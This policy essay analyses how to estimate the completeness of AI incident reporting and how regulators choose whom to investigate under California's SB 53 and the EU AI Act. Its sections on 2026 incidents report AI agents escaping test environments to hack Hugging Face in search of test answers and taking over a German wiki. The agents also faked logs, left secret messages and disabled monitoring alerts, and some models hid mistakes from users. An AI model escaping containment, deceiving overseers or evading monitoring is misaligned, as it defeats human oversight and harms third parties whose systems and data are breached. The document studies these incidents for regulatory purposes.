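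Regulators could learn most of what they need by asking which of three bands a model's compute falls into: below the threshold, up to twice the threshold, or above that. The answer would reveal much less about a company's methods than the model's parameter count or the size of its training data would. Measurement errors would change the answer only for models near the edge of a band.

Compute figures collected after training show how many models the rule covers, but not whether developers changed their plans to avoid it. To learn that, a regulator would need developers' plans from before training, and a company that intends to avoid the rule has a reason to understate them. An outside check would help, and Ansari points out that cloud companies' billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long. Those records don't cover what a developer trains in its own data centres.

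## How many serious incidents are found and reported

A report reaches the regulator only if somebody at the company notices the incident, decides that it meets the legal definition and sends the report. A regulator that receives few reports can't tell from the number alone which of these steps kept other incidents from being reported.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 serious incidents happen in a year. Developers notice 60, judge that 30 of those meet the legal definition, and report 24. Better monitoring could catch some of the 40 they missed, and a wider definition could cover some of the 30 they excluded. Punishing developers who hide reportable incidents would add at most six reports, so a legislature that blamed concealment for the low number of reports would be addressing the smallest of the three losses.

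Reporting completeness is the share of reportable incidents that reach the regulator, so it leaves out serious incidents that actually fall outside the legal definition. If the law in this example covered only the 24 incidents that developers reported, completeness would be 100 per cent, but the regulator would still be unaware of 76 serious incidents.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes how agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test.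 The investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* records OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

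OpenAI had some warning. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and the complaint alleges that it ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. No court has tested the allegations. A company can notice an incident only in part, because its logs can hold the evidence for weeks before anyone works out what happened.

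In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and Reuters broke the story in early September. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about the takeover and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Global News adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public.

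Other developers besides OpenAI have had such incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta has also found that its systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

On 16 September, OpenAI published six further cases, including models that hid mistakes from users and models that uploaded files to public websites so that they could cite them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered at least three of the cases on 25 May, 114 days before it published them, and others on 9 July and 9 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. The complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but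 the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's account of the episode later that month.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | Made public | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by its own account | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | No, according to Mission Local |
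| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May | Not publicly known | Before Reuters' report | Early September, by Reuters | No, according to Mission Local |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | When Hugging Face told it, by its own account | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | No, according to a state official |
| OpenAI's six further cases | October 2025 to August 2026 | OpenAI | 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, for those with published dates | 16 September, by OpenAI | Depends on the clause about deceptive models |
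| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI | Within minutes | Late September, by OpenAI | Depends on the clause about deceptive models |

The publication date is the latest date by which a government could have learned of each incident, and developers may have told officials privately before then. California's emergency-services officials had discussed the Hugging Face attack at a legislative hearing by 10 August.

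The table can't provide a detection rate because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed and that later became public. It also overrepresents attacks on outsiders, who may notice and complain, compared with failures that stay inside a company's own systems.

According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit but had told state investigators of more than 80. If these figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported at most a third of the incidents it knew of. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The totals also depend on how analysts count incidents, since they could record the Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents, as one incident or many.

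### The gap in California's definition

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Under the law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk by mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the loss of privacy for five datasets is far below that.

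The clause on deceptive models comes closest to applying, and it requires no injury. Mission Local reports that METR, a research nonprofit that studies AI models, found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. But the clause excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, and it requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

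The exclusion does not obviously apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, and faking logs is different. A developer could answer that covering one's tracks is part of hacking, or that breaking into one company to cheat on a test shows no catastrophic risk. The law can reasonably be read either way, and the developer is the first to decide whether the incident must be reported. Anyone who expects developers to read the law in their own favour should therefore expect few reports under this clause.

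Whether the attack met the broader European definition would depend on how serious the harm was and on whose data the agents opened.

Even a wider definition of a reportable incident in California would have added little in the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI had learned of the attack on 16 July, SB 53's fifteen-day deadline would have fallen on 31 July, ten days after the company announced the attack. A duty to report could have added more in the German wiki case, because there was no alert victim to raise the alarm. If OpenAI knew by the end of May, the state would have learned of the case by mid-June, more than two months before Reuters published it.

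### Proposals to widen it

In August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that on 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He published their recommendations two months later. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says they would widen incident reporting, cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and protect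 contractors and former employees who speak up. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that companies would need independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. These are proposals, and legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

Keeping the definition narrow could prevent minor reports from hiding the serious ones. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". However, a law that requires reports only after death or injury gives officials no warning from failures that happen to hurt nobody. The control failure at OpenAI would have been the same if the agents had entered a hospital's network.

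A wider definition also makes the law's effect harder to measure. If California starts counting losses of control that injure nobody, the number of reports will rise even if developers and their models behave as before. The state could keep the counts comparable over time by continuing to publish a separate total for incidents that meet the old definition.

### No official count yet

California has not yet published how many reports it has received. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services links to a portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents, but gives no total. The office must produce annual summaries beginning on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Office does not seem to have published a count either.

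California's first total will cover incidents that the office has reviewed, which may differ from those reported to it, because the office must review developers' reports but may choose which of the public's reports to review. Two people may also report the same incident.

A total of zero would be especially hard to interpret, because it could result either from no incident that year meeting the definition or from developers failing to report those that did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues list getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

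### Whether developers report what they know

Some people expect developers to hide what they can, because a report may frighten customers and investors and give prosecutors evidence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports this view, since NPR notes that the state drew on the company's own disclosures. The state wants a court order and civil penalties, and OpenAI complains that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified. Rivals may conclude that disclosing less is safer.

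Others expect the law to bring incidents to light, because large developers can be fined for failing to report them. Officials can also press for information after an incident becomes known. OpenAI told California's investigators about far more losses of control than it had told the public, although the state still accuses it of stonewalling. Developers also take a legal risk by staying silent, since California is suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about how safe its products are.

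Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lost business and legal trouble. If the company hides the incident, it pays nothing unless the truth comes out. In that case it pays $51 million, made up of the original $20 million, a $1 million fine and another $30 million because customers and courts punish the cover-up. A company that cares only about money will hide the incident if the probability of discovery, p, is below about 39 per cent (51p < 20). Without the fine, the cut-off would be 40 per cent. With the fine but without the extra cost of a cover-up, it would be 95 per cent. In this example, the fine hardly affects the decision, while the punishment for concealment and the chance of discovery affect it greatly.

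Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* predicts that California will rely on them to learn whether companies comply. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not stop them from reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An engineer with other duties who happened to discover the takeover of the German wiki might not be covered, and might doubt that a dormant website posed a catastrophic risk. Older protections that apply to all employees may help that engineer.

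*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The November recommendation to include contractors and former employees would protect people who know about incidents but no longer depend on the company for a salary. Even with legal protection, employees may stay silent if they fear for their careers, and the state alleges that OpenAI discouraged staff from speaking up about safety.

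Reputation can also favour disclosure. OpenAI's September framework commits it to publishing incidents that no law requires it to report. AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) reports that the framework covers development and testing as well as public use, and that an incident can qualify even if it harmed no one and isn't part of a pattern. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, though complex cases may take longer.

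As written, OpenAI's reporting scheme covers more incidents than SB 53 does, but OpenAI decides which cases qualify and can change the scheme when it likes. It said its six initial reports were incomplete and did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents, and it warned against using them to estimate how often such behaviour happens.

The events of 2026 do little to settle whether developers would comply with a legal duty to report. OpenAI stayed silent about the German wiki, but on the usual reading of SB 53 it was free to do so. It might have behaved differently under a clear duty with a penalty attached. No developer is publicly known yet to have met or broken such a duty under SB 53.

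### Completeness in older reporting systems

Older reporting systems provide some evidence of how many incidents can go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects doctors and others reported with those that researchers found by closer monitoring. In the median study, 94 per cent of side effects went unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85 per cent.

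American employers are legally required to record workplace injuries, and the federal government uses their records for its annual survey. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed By the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) compared the survey with other records in Michigan, including workers' compensation claims, and estimated that the survey missed up to 68 per cent of work-related injuries and illnesses.

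These figures may be too low for AI incidents. A busy doctor may not realise that a drug caused a patient's symptoms, and usually has little to lose by not reporting them. By contrast, only a few companies train models above the threshold. They have lawyers and detailed computer logs, and journalists watch them. If an incident is large, a victim such as Hugging Face may also announce it.

These figures could also be too high for AI, because AI agents can hide what they do and drugs can't. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI discovered in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If so, the share of incidents found and reported could fall as models improve, even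 if companies become more honest. The employers' figure may be more relevant than the doctors', because an employer, like an AI developer, reports on its own failures.

### From reports to incidents

Dividing the number of reports by completeness gives the number of reportable incidents. Suppose, in another invented example, that a state receives 12 reports in a year, each about a different incident that meets the definition. Someone who thinks AI developers are no better at reporting than doctors are with serious drug reactions might put completeness at 0.15. Someone who trusts legal duties and whistleblowers might put it at 0.9. Then:

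- fewest incidents = 12 / 0.9, or about 13
- most incidents = 12 / 0.15 = 80

The state can say that between about 13 and 80 reportable incidents happened. Evidence against very poor reporting would narrow this range more than evidence against nearly perfect reporting. Raising the lower limit on completeness from 0.15 to 0.3 halves the maximum to 40, while cutting the upper limit from 0.9 to 0.75 only raises the minimum from 13 to 16.

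Suppose the state had received these 12 reports under a voluntary scheme, and then received 30 in the first year of a reporting law with the same definition. The public could not tell from these counts whether incidents rose or fell. If completeness was 0.6 in both years, incidents rose from 20 to 50. But if the law raised completeness from 0.2 to 0.75, incidents fell from 60 to 40.

If c₀ is completeness before the law and c₁ completeness after it, then:

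incidents after / incidents before = (30 / c₁) / (12 / c₀) = 2.5 / (c₁ / c₀).

Incidents rose unless completeness grew by a factor of 2.5 or more. If completeness was between 0.15 and 0.9 at both times, it could have grown as much as sixfold or shrunk to a sixth.

| Assumption about completeness | Incidents after the law, as a multiple of those before |
|---|---|
| Between 0.15 and 0.9 in each year | 0.42 to 15 |
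| It did not fall | 0.42 to 2.5 |
| It did not fall, and at most doubled | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| It stayed the same | 2.5 |
| It did not rise | 2.5 to 15 |

Most people would accept that a reporting law doesn't make reporting less complete. That assumption rules out the largest increases in incidents, but incidents could still have fallen by more than half. To conclude that they rose, an analyst has to limit how much reporting improved, and knowing how complete it was before the law can be enough. If completeness was already above 0.36, it could not have grown 2.5 times without passing 0.9, so incidents must have risen.

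The case in the last row of the table is plausible. A company that fears prosecution might ask its lawyers to read the definition more narrowly, or search less thoroughly for incidents it would have to report. Reporting could also become less complete because newer models hide their actions better. In either case, incidents would have risen by more than reports did.

Even a real increase in incidents would not show that the law had failed. Suppose incidents rose from 20 to 50 while developers ran three times as many agents. Without the law, incidents might have tripled too, to 60, in which case the law prevented ten. Or they might have risen only to 40, in which case the law coincided with ten extra incidents. A comparison with the previous year can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show how many incidents there would have been without the law.

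A rising count gives the regulator more to work with, so it is easier to defend as evidence that the law improved information. The analyst still has to subtract the reports that would have arrived under the voluntary scheme. A falling count is no easier to interpret, because reports would drop if developers had fewer incidents or if they stopped looking for them.

### What independent detection would add

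An independent list of incidents narrows these ranges by showing how many known incidents the developers left out. Suppose victims, security researchers and whistleblowers find ten reportable incidents from the year with 12 reports. Four of these are among the 12, and six are new to the state. At least 12 + 6 = 18 incidents happened that year, so completeness was at most 12/18, or 0.67.

We can use the overlap to estimate the total number of incidents, but only if we assume that outsiders are equally likely to find reported and unreported ones. Developers had reported four of the ten incidents that outsiders found, so the estimated share of incidents reported is 0.4. With twelve reports, the estimated total is 12 / 0.4 = 30 incidents. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark some animals and check what share of a later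 catch is marked.

| Assumption about outsiders | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| None, and no outside list | 13 to 80 |
| None, but they find ten, including four of the 12 reported | 18 to 80 |
| They find reported incidents more easily | 30 to 80 |
| They find both kinds equally easily | 30 |
| They find unreported incidents more easily | 18 to 30 |

If conspicuous attacks, like the one on Hugging Face, are hard for both companies and outsiders to miss, outsiders would find reported incidents more easily than unreported ones. Whistleblowers would have the opposite effect, because an employee has more reason to come forward when the company has kept quiet. The outside list has only ten incidents, so chance could also shift the estimates considerably.

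California will have part of such a list from 2027, when the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals of employees' reports and the emergency office must publish totals of incidents. Outsiders can't match the two sets because neither will identify the incidents. State officials with access to the underlying reports could match them and publish the overlap without naming any company.

Random audits would make the assumption of equal chances much easier to believe. Suppose an auditor examines a random half of all developers' test and usage logs and finds 15 reportable incidents, six of which the developers had reported. This again gives a completeness of 0.4 and about 30 incidents in total, and the auditor can reduce the sampling error by examining more logs. But the auditor can't find incidents that the logs didn't record. If the logs recorded only three-quarters of all incidents, including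 every reported one, the true number would be 40 and completeness would be 0.3.

The outside investigations of 2026 were much more limited than this. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted METR and another group, Redwood Research, to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. Their findings help explain the attack, but a period chosen because of a known attack can't show how often incidents happen in other weeks.

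An auditor that depends on a developer for access may also hesitate to press for more. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. CalMatters reports that the governor's experts suggest licensing auditors and having state officials assign their work. To estimate how complete incident reporting is, the state would also need to let auditors pick logs at random and require them to state how many of the incidents they found had already been reported to the regulator.

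## How regulators choose whom to investigate

When officials learn of an incident, they must decide whether to open a case. Anyone who later compares the developers they investigated with those they didn't needs to know how officials chose, because the two groups may have differed before any investigation began.

### Rival accounts of officials

Accounts differ on whether officials investigate the developers that look riskiest or those where an investigation would prevent the most harm. These can be different companies. *Targeting the Majority*, a 2006 article on racial profiling, argues that deterrence should concentrate on "marginal offenders", people as likely to obey the law as to break it, who don't necessarily belong to the group that commits the most crime. Similarly, a letter to a careless AI company that would repair its test environment in response does more good than one to a reckless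 company that would ignore any inquiry, even though the reckless company may be riskier.

A more pessimistic account is that officials lack the staff or political backing to open many cases, and that they open most of the few they do under pressure from news coverage.

Officials may also just want to win cases. *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence* (Manski 2005) describes earlier economic models in which police try to maximise the number of successful searches minus the cost of searching. A prosecutor with that aim might prefer to investigate developers that keep good records, because their violations are easier to prove.

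### Europe's first requests

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that these powers are meant to be used in escalating steps. The office first asks for documents. If the response is insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require changes or, in the extreme case, take the model off the European market. A company can avoid a formal finding by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

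The office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better, because Borak (2026) described the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

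It is less clear whether companies had to answer the requests. Mondaq calls them legally binding and says the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring one, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor joined informal talks with the office. Because these companies had an obvious gap in their paperwork, one can learn little from these requests about how officials choose safety cases. The other set, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, as one would expect if officials pursue the developers that look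 riskiest.

Later steps also fit that account. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a press report that the office questioned the two companies about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches of three organisations, after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further questions in November about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

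However, officials can only pursue the risks they know about. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials in July, both companies had told them about the incidents before the public learned of them. A developer that had worse incidents but disclosed less might have received no follow-up questions. Christoph notes that in its guidelines the Commission also promises more trust to companies that sign the Code of Practice and more information requests to those that don't, though refusing to sign may or may not indicate danger.

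There is good evidence that the office is short of staff. In May, Christoph described the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cited a report in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission has since appointed a lead scientific adviser. It is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it will need people to run them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and others ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their compute and test results.

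The evidence about political will is more mixed. Four months without a fine proves little, because enforcement was also slow under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. However, President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal cases to increase the tension. Repeated postponement would support the pessimistic account, but legal doubt could also explain it, since the AI Act exempts some research activities and the incidents happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment.

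### Enforcement in the United States

In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. The lawsuit followed in November.

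California's suit against OpenAI is not known to include a claim under SB 53. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which rest on laws that apply to any business. No penalty case under SB 53 is publicly known. Analysts should therefore be cautious about attributing the suit to SB 53, since the state might have brought it without that law.

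The case weakens the claim that officials lack the will to act, at least in California. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for half, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued one of the two companies. In TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, the Attorney General calls scrutiny of both companies "a top priority for our office".

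Suing OpenAI first also fits the view that officials pursue the developer that looks riskiest, since Bonta counts 80 known incidents at OpenAI. But part of that count comes from what OpenAI told his investigators. Other developers may have fewer incidents, or officials may know less about the incidents they have.

Reuters reported on 30 September that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. An inquiry into the whole industry is evidence of some willingness to act, but it is little evidence of how the FTC would choose a company to prosecute.

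California may not yet have a settled method for choosing cases under SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues noted that it still had to decide in November how to triage incident reports. Regulators and developers also compete for the same experts. One member of the group that wrote Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie study has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers now works at OpenAI.

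Nothing in this record directly supports the view that officials act where they can prevent the most harm. Testing this would require knowing what each investigation changed and what the investigations that never happened would have changed. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the AI Office would probably begin with problems common to all providers. This gives the view a little indirect support, because fixing a common weakness could prevent many incidents at once.

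### What the choice of cases implies

In a hypothetical case, officials investigate a fifth of developers. Over the next year, 10 per cent of the investigated developers and 15 per cent of the rest have a serious incident. A legislator wants to know how the share of developers with an incident would change if officials investigated every developer instead of none.

The method is the same as for covered and uncovered models. Let u be the share of uninvestigated developers that would have had an incident if officials had investigated them, and v the share of investigated developers that would have had one otherwise. Then:

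- rate with every developer investigated = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × u = 0.02 + 0.8u
- rate with none investigated = 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × v = 0.12 + 0.2v
- effect = −0.10 + 0.8u − 0.2v

If officials instead extended investigation from the present fifth to everyone, the incident rate would go from 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14 to 0.02 + 0.8u, a change of −0.12 + 0.8u.

| Assumption about officials | Range of u | Range of v | Everyone instead of no one | Everyone instead of a fifth |
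|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.30 to 0.70 | −0.12 to 0.68 |
| They choose the action that minimises each developer's incidents | 0.15 to 1 | 0.10 to 1 | −0.18 to 0.68 | 0 to 0.68 |
| They investigate the riskiest developers | 0 to 0.10 | 0.15 to 1 | −0.30 to −0.05 | −0.12 to −0.04 |
| Their choice is unrelated to risk | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| They investigate the safest developers | 0.10 to 1 | 0 to 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.70 | −0.04 to 0.68 |

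The case for investigating more developers is weaker if officials already choose well. If they make the best choice for every developer, they have left alone only those that an investigation would not help, so investigating those too would achieve nothing at best. Similarly, if a doctor has prescribed a drug to exactly the patients it helps, giving it to the others cannot improve their health.

If officials simply pursue the riskiest developers, the records are much more encouraging. Like the covered models, the investigated developers were riskier but still had fewer incidents than the rest, so investigation must have helped. Investigating the other developers would cut their incident rate from 15 per cent to 10 or less. The same contrast between accounts of how officials choose arose with Utah's judges.

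The upper limit of 0.68 allows for investigations causing many incidents, perhaps because engineers answer lawyers' questions instead of watching their models. A reader who finds this implausible can assume that an investigation never causes an incident. If officials also make the best choice for every developer, investigating everyone instead of no one changes the incident rate by between −0.18 and 0, and investigating more than the current fifth of developers does not change it.

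This favourable view of officials assumes they have enough staff to investigate every developer that would benefit. Suppose instead that they can investigate only a fifth of developers and that they choose well but imperfectly, so the group they pick benefits on average, and by at least as much as the rest would. Developers outside the group could then benefit too, and the effect of investigating everyone instead of no one lies between −0.30 and 0.68, a range almost as wide as with no assumption. When officials are short of staff, we therefore lose most of what we could conclude from trusting their judgement.

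It also matters whether the developers that look riskiest really are. If officials mostly investigate companies that disclose their incidents, and those companies are more careful than the rest, the last row of the table applies and investigation could be harmful. The conclusion that investigation reduces incidents has a breakdown point of five percentage points, the gap between the two groups' incident rates, so it could fail if the groups' underlying risk differed by that much. A difference that large is plausible, because the European and Californian cases began with incidents that developers or their victims had disclosed.

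Staff shortages cause a further difficulty. An office that investigated five times as many developers without hiring anyone would have a fifth of the time for each, and the records contain no investigations done in so little time. Without assumptions about how well such investigations would work, the effect of investigating every developer this way rather than none lies between −0.32 and 0.88. A legislature that wants to rely on the table has to pay for investigations as thorough as the existing ones.

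### Developers that officials never investigate

So far, each investigation has affected only the company under investigation. Much of the purpose of enforcement is to change how everyone else behaves.

Suppose we change the invented case so that officials pick developers at random. If no developer feared an investigation, 30 per cent would have an incident. The risk of being investigated makes all of them more careful, which lowers the rate to 15 per cent, and an investigation lowers it to 10 per cent among those investigated. Comparing investigated and uninvestigated developers gives a benefit of 5 percentage points, but investigating everyone instead of no one would reduce the rate by 20 points. The comparison misses the other 15 points because the uninvestigated developers have already become more careful.

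Deterrence therefore invalidates the table's ranges for investigating everyone instead of no one, since nobody has observed how developers behave with no chance of investigation. The weaker claim that more scrutiny never increases the number of incidents may still be believable. At the present level of scrutiny, 14 per cent of developers have an incident. If the weaker claim holds, the rate would be between 0 and 14 per cent with everyone investigated, and between 14 and 100 per cent with no one investigated. The effect of investigating everyone instead of no one would then lie between −1 and 0. Extending investigation from a fifth of developers to all of them would change the rate by between −0.14 and 0.

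Even an assumption this weak can exclude some policies, as Manski shows.

### How much scrutiny to apply

Manski's 2006 paper in the *Economic Journal* concerns police searches. An authority chooses t, the share of people it searches. A share p(t) of the population commits an offence, and the authority does not know how p(t) depends on t. It knows only the present search rate r and offence rate q, and it assumes that p(t) never rises as t rises. That assumption can hold even if people misjudge the search rate, as long as their estimates rise and fall with it.

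The authority wants to minimise the total cost of crime and searching. If a search catches offenders before they do any damage, the cost per person is

a × p(t) × (1 − t) + b × p(t) × t + c × t,

where a is the harm from a completed offence, b the cost of punishing an offender and c the cost of a search. If a search comes only after the damage, it can't prevent the offence it uncovers, and the first term becomes a × p(t). Searching then helps only by deterring people.

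As an example with invented numbers, suppose that officials investigate 20 per cent of AI developers and that 10 per cent of developers violate safety rules. A completed violation costs society $200 million on average, and punishment costs nothing. The table compares investigations that cost $5 million with ones that cost $50 million. Its last column replaces the weak assumption with a much stronger one, that violations fall linearly as officials investigate more developers, reaching zero when they investigate everyone.

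| When officials investigate | Cost of each investigation | If more scrutiny never increases violations | If violations fall in a straight line to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before harm | $5 million | Rates below 20% are ruled out | The best rate is 90% |
| Before harm | $50 million | Rates above 52% are ruled out | The best rate is 0% |
| After harm | $5 million | No rate is ruled out | The best rate is 100% |
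| After harm | $50 million | Rates above 60% are ruled out | The best rate is 0% |

When a $5 million investigation catches violations before they do harm, cutting back on investigations is a mistake, however strong or weak deterrence is. At least 10 per cent of developers would still violate the rules at any lower rate of investigation, so each investigation would prevent at least $20 million of harm on average. This conclusion holds as long as more than 2.5 per cent of developers violate the rules at the present rate of investigation, so officials don't need to know the exact violation rate.

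When an investigation costs $50 million, the weak assumption instead rules out very high investigation rates. Violations and investigations now cost a total of $26 million per developer if officials investigate before harm occurs. Investigating more than 52 per cent of developers would cost more than that, even if it eliminated every violation.

Under the weak assumption, many rates remain possible choices, so regulators need a further principle to choose among them. Manski considers picking the rate whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If each investigation before harm costs $5 million, this rate is 84 per cent. A lower rate could miss the chance to stop more violations, and a higher one could waste money if slightly more scrutiny than today would have deterred everyone.

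The European and Californian investigations into the Hugging Face attack began after the harm was done. They may prevent further incidents at OpenAI, but for other companies their value is as a deterrent. If the Commission's test environments let it find dangerous behaviour before a release, the case for using them would depend less on how developers react.

Manski's calculation also needs a violation rate that AI regulators don't have. They see violations mainly at the companies they investigate. If those are the riskiest companies, the rate regulators find will be higher than the rate among all developers. The calculation assumes that an investigation catches every violation, but some will be missed. In the invented case, cutting back would still be a mistake if investigations caught more than a quarter of violations.

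Manski also assumes that officials choose whom to search by characteristics people can't change. AI developers can change many of the things that attract regulators' attention, including their training compute and how much they disclose. If officials mainly investigate companies that admit to incidents, more scrutiny could reduce admissions even while it reduced violations. Manski leaves out the possibility that one person's decision to offend depends on how many others do, which he says would make the problem much harder. Developers racing one another may well behave this way.

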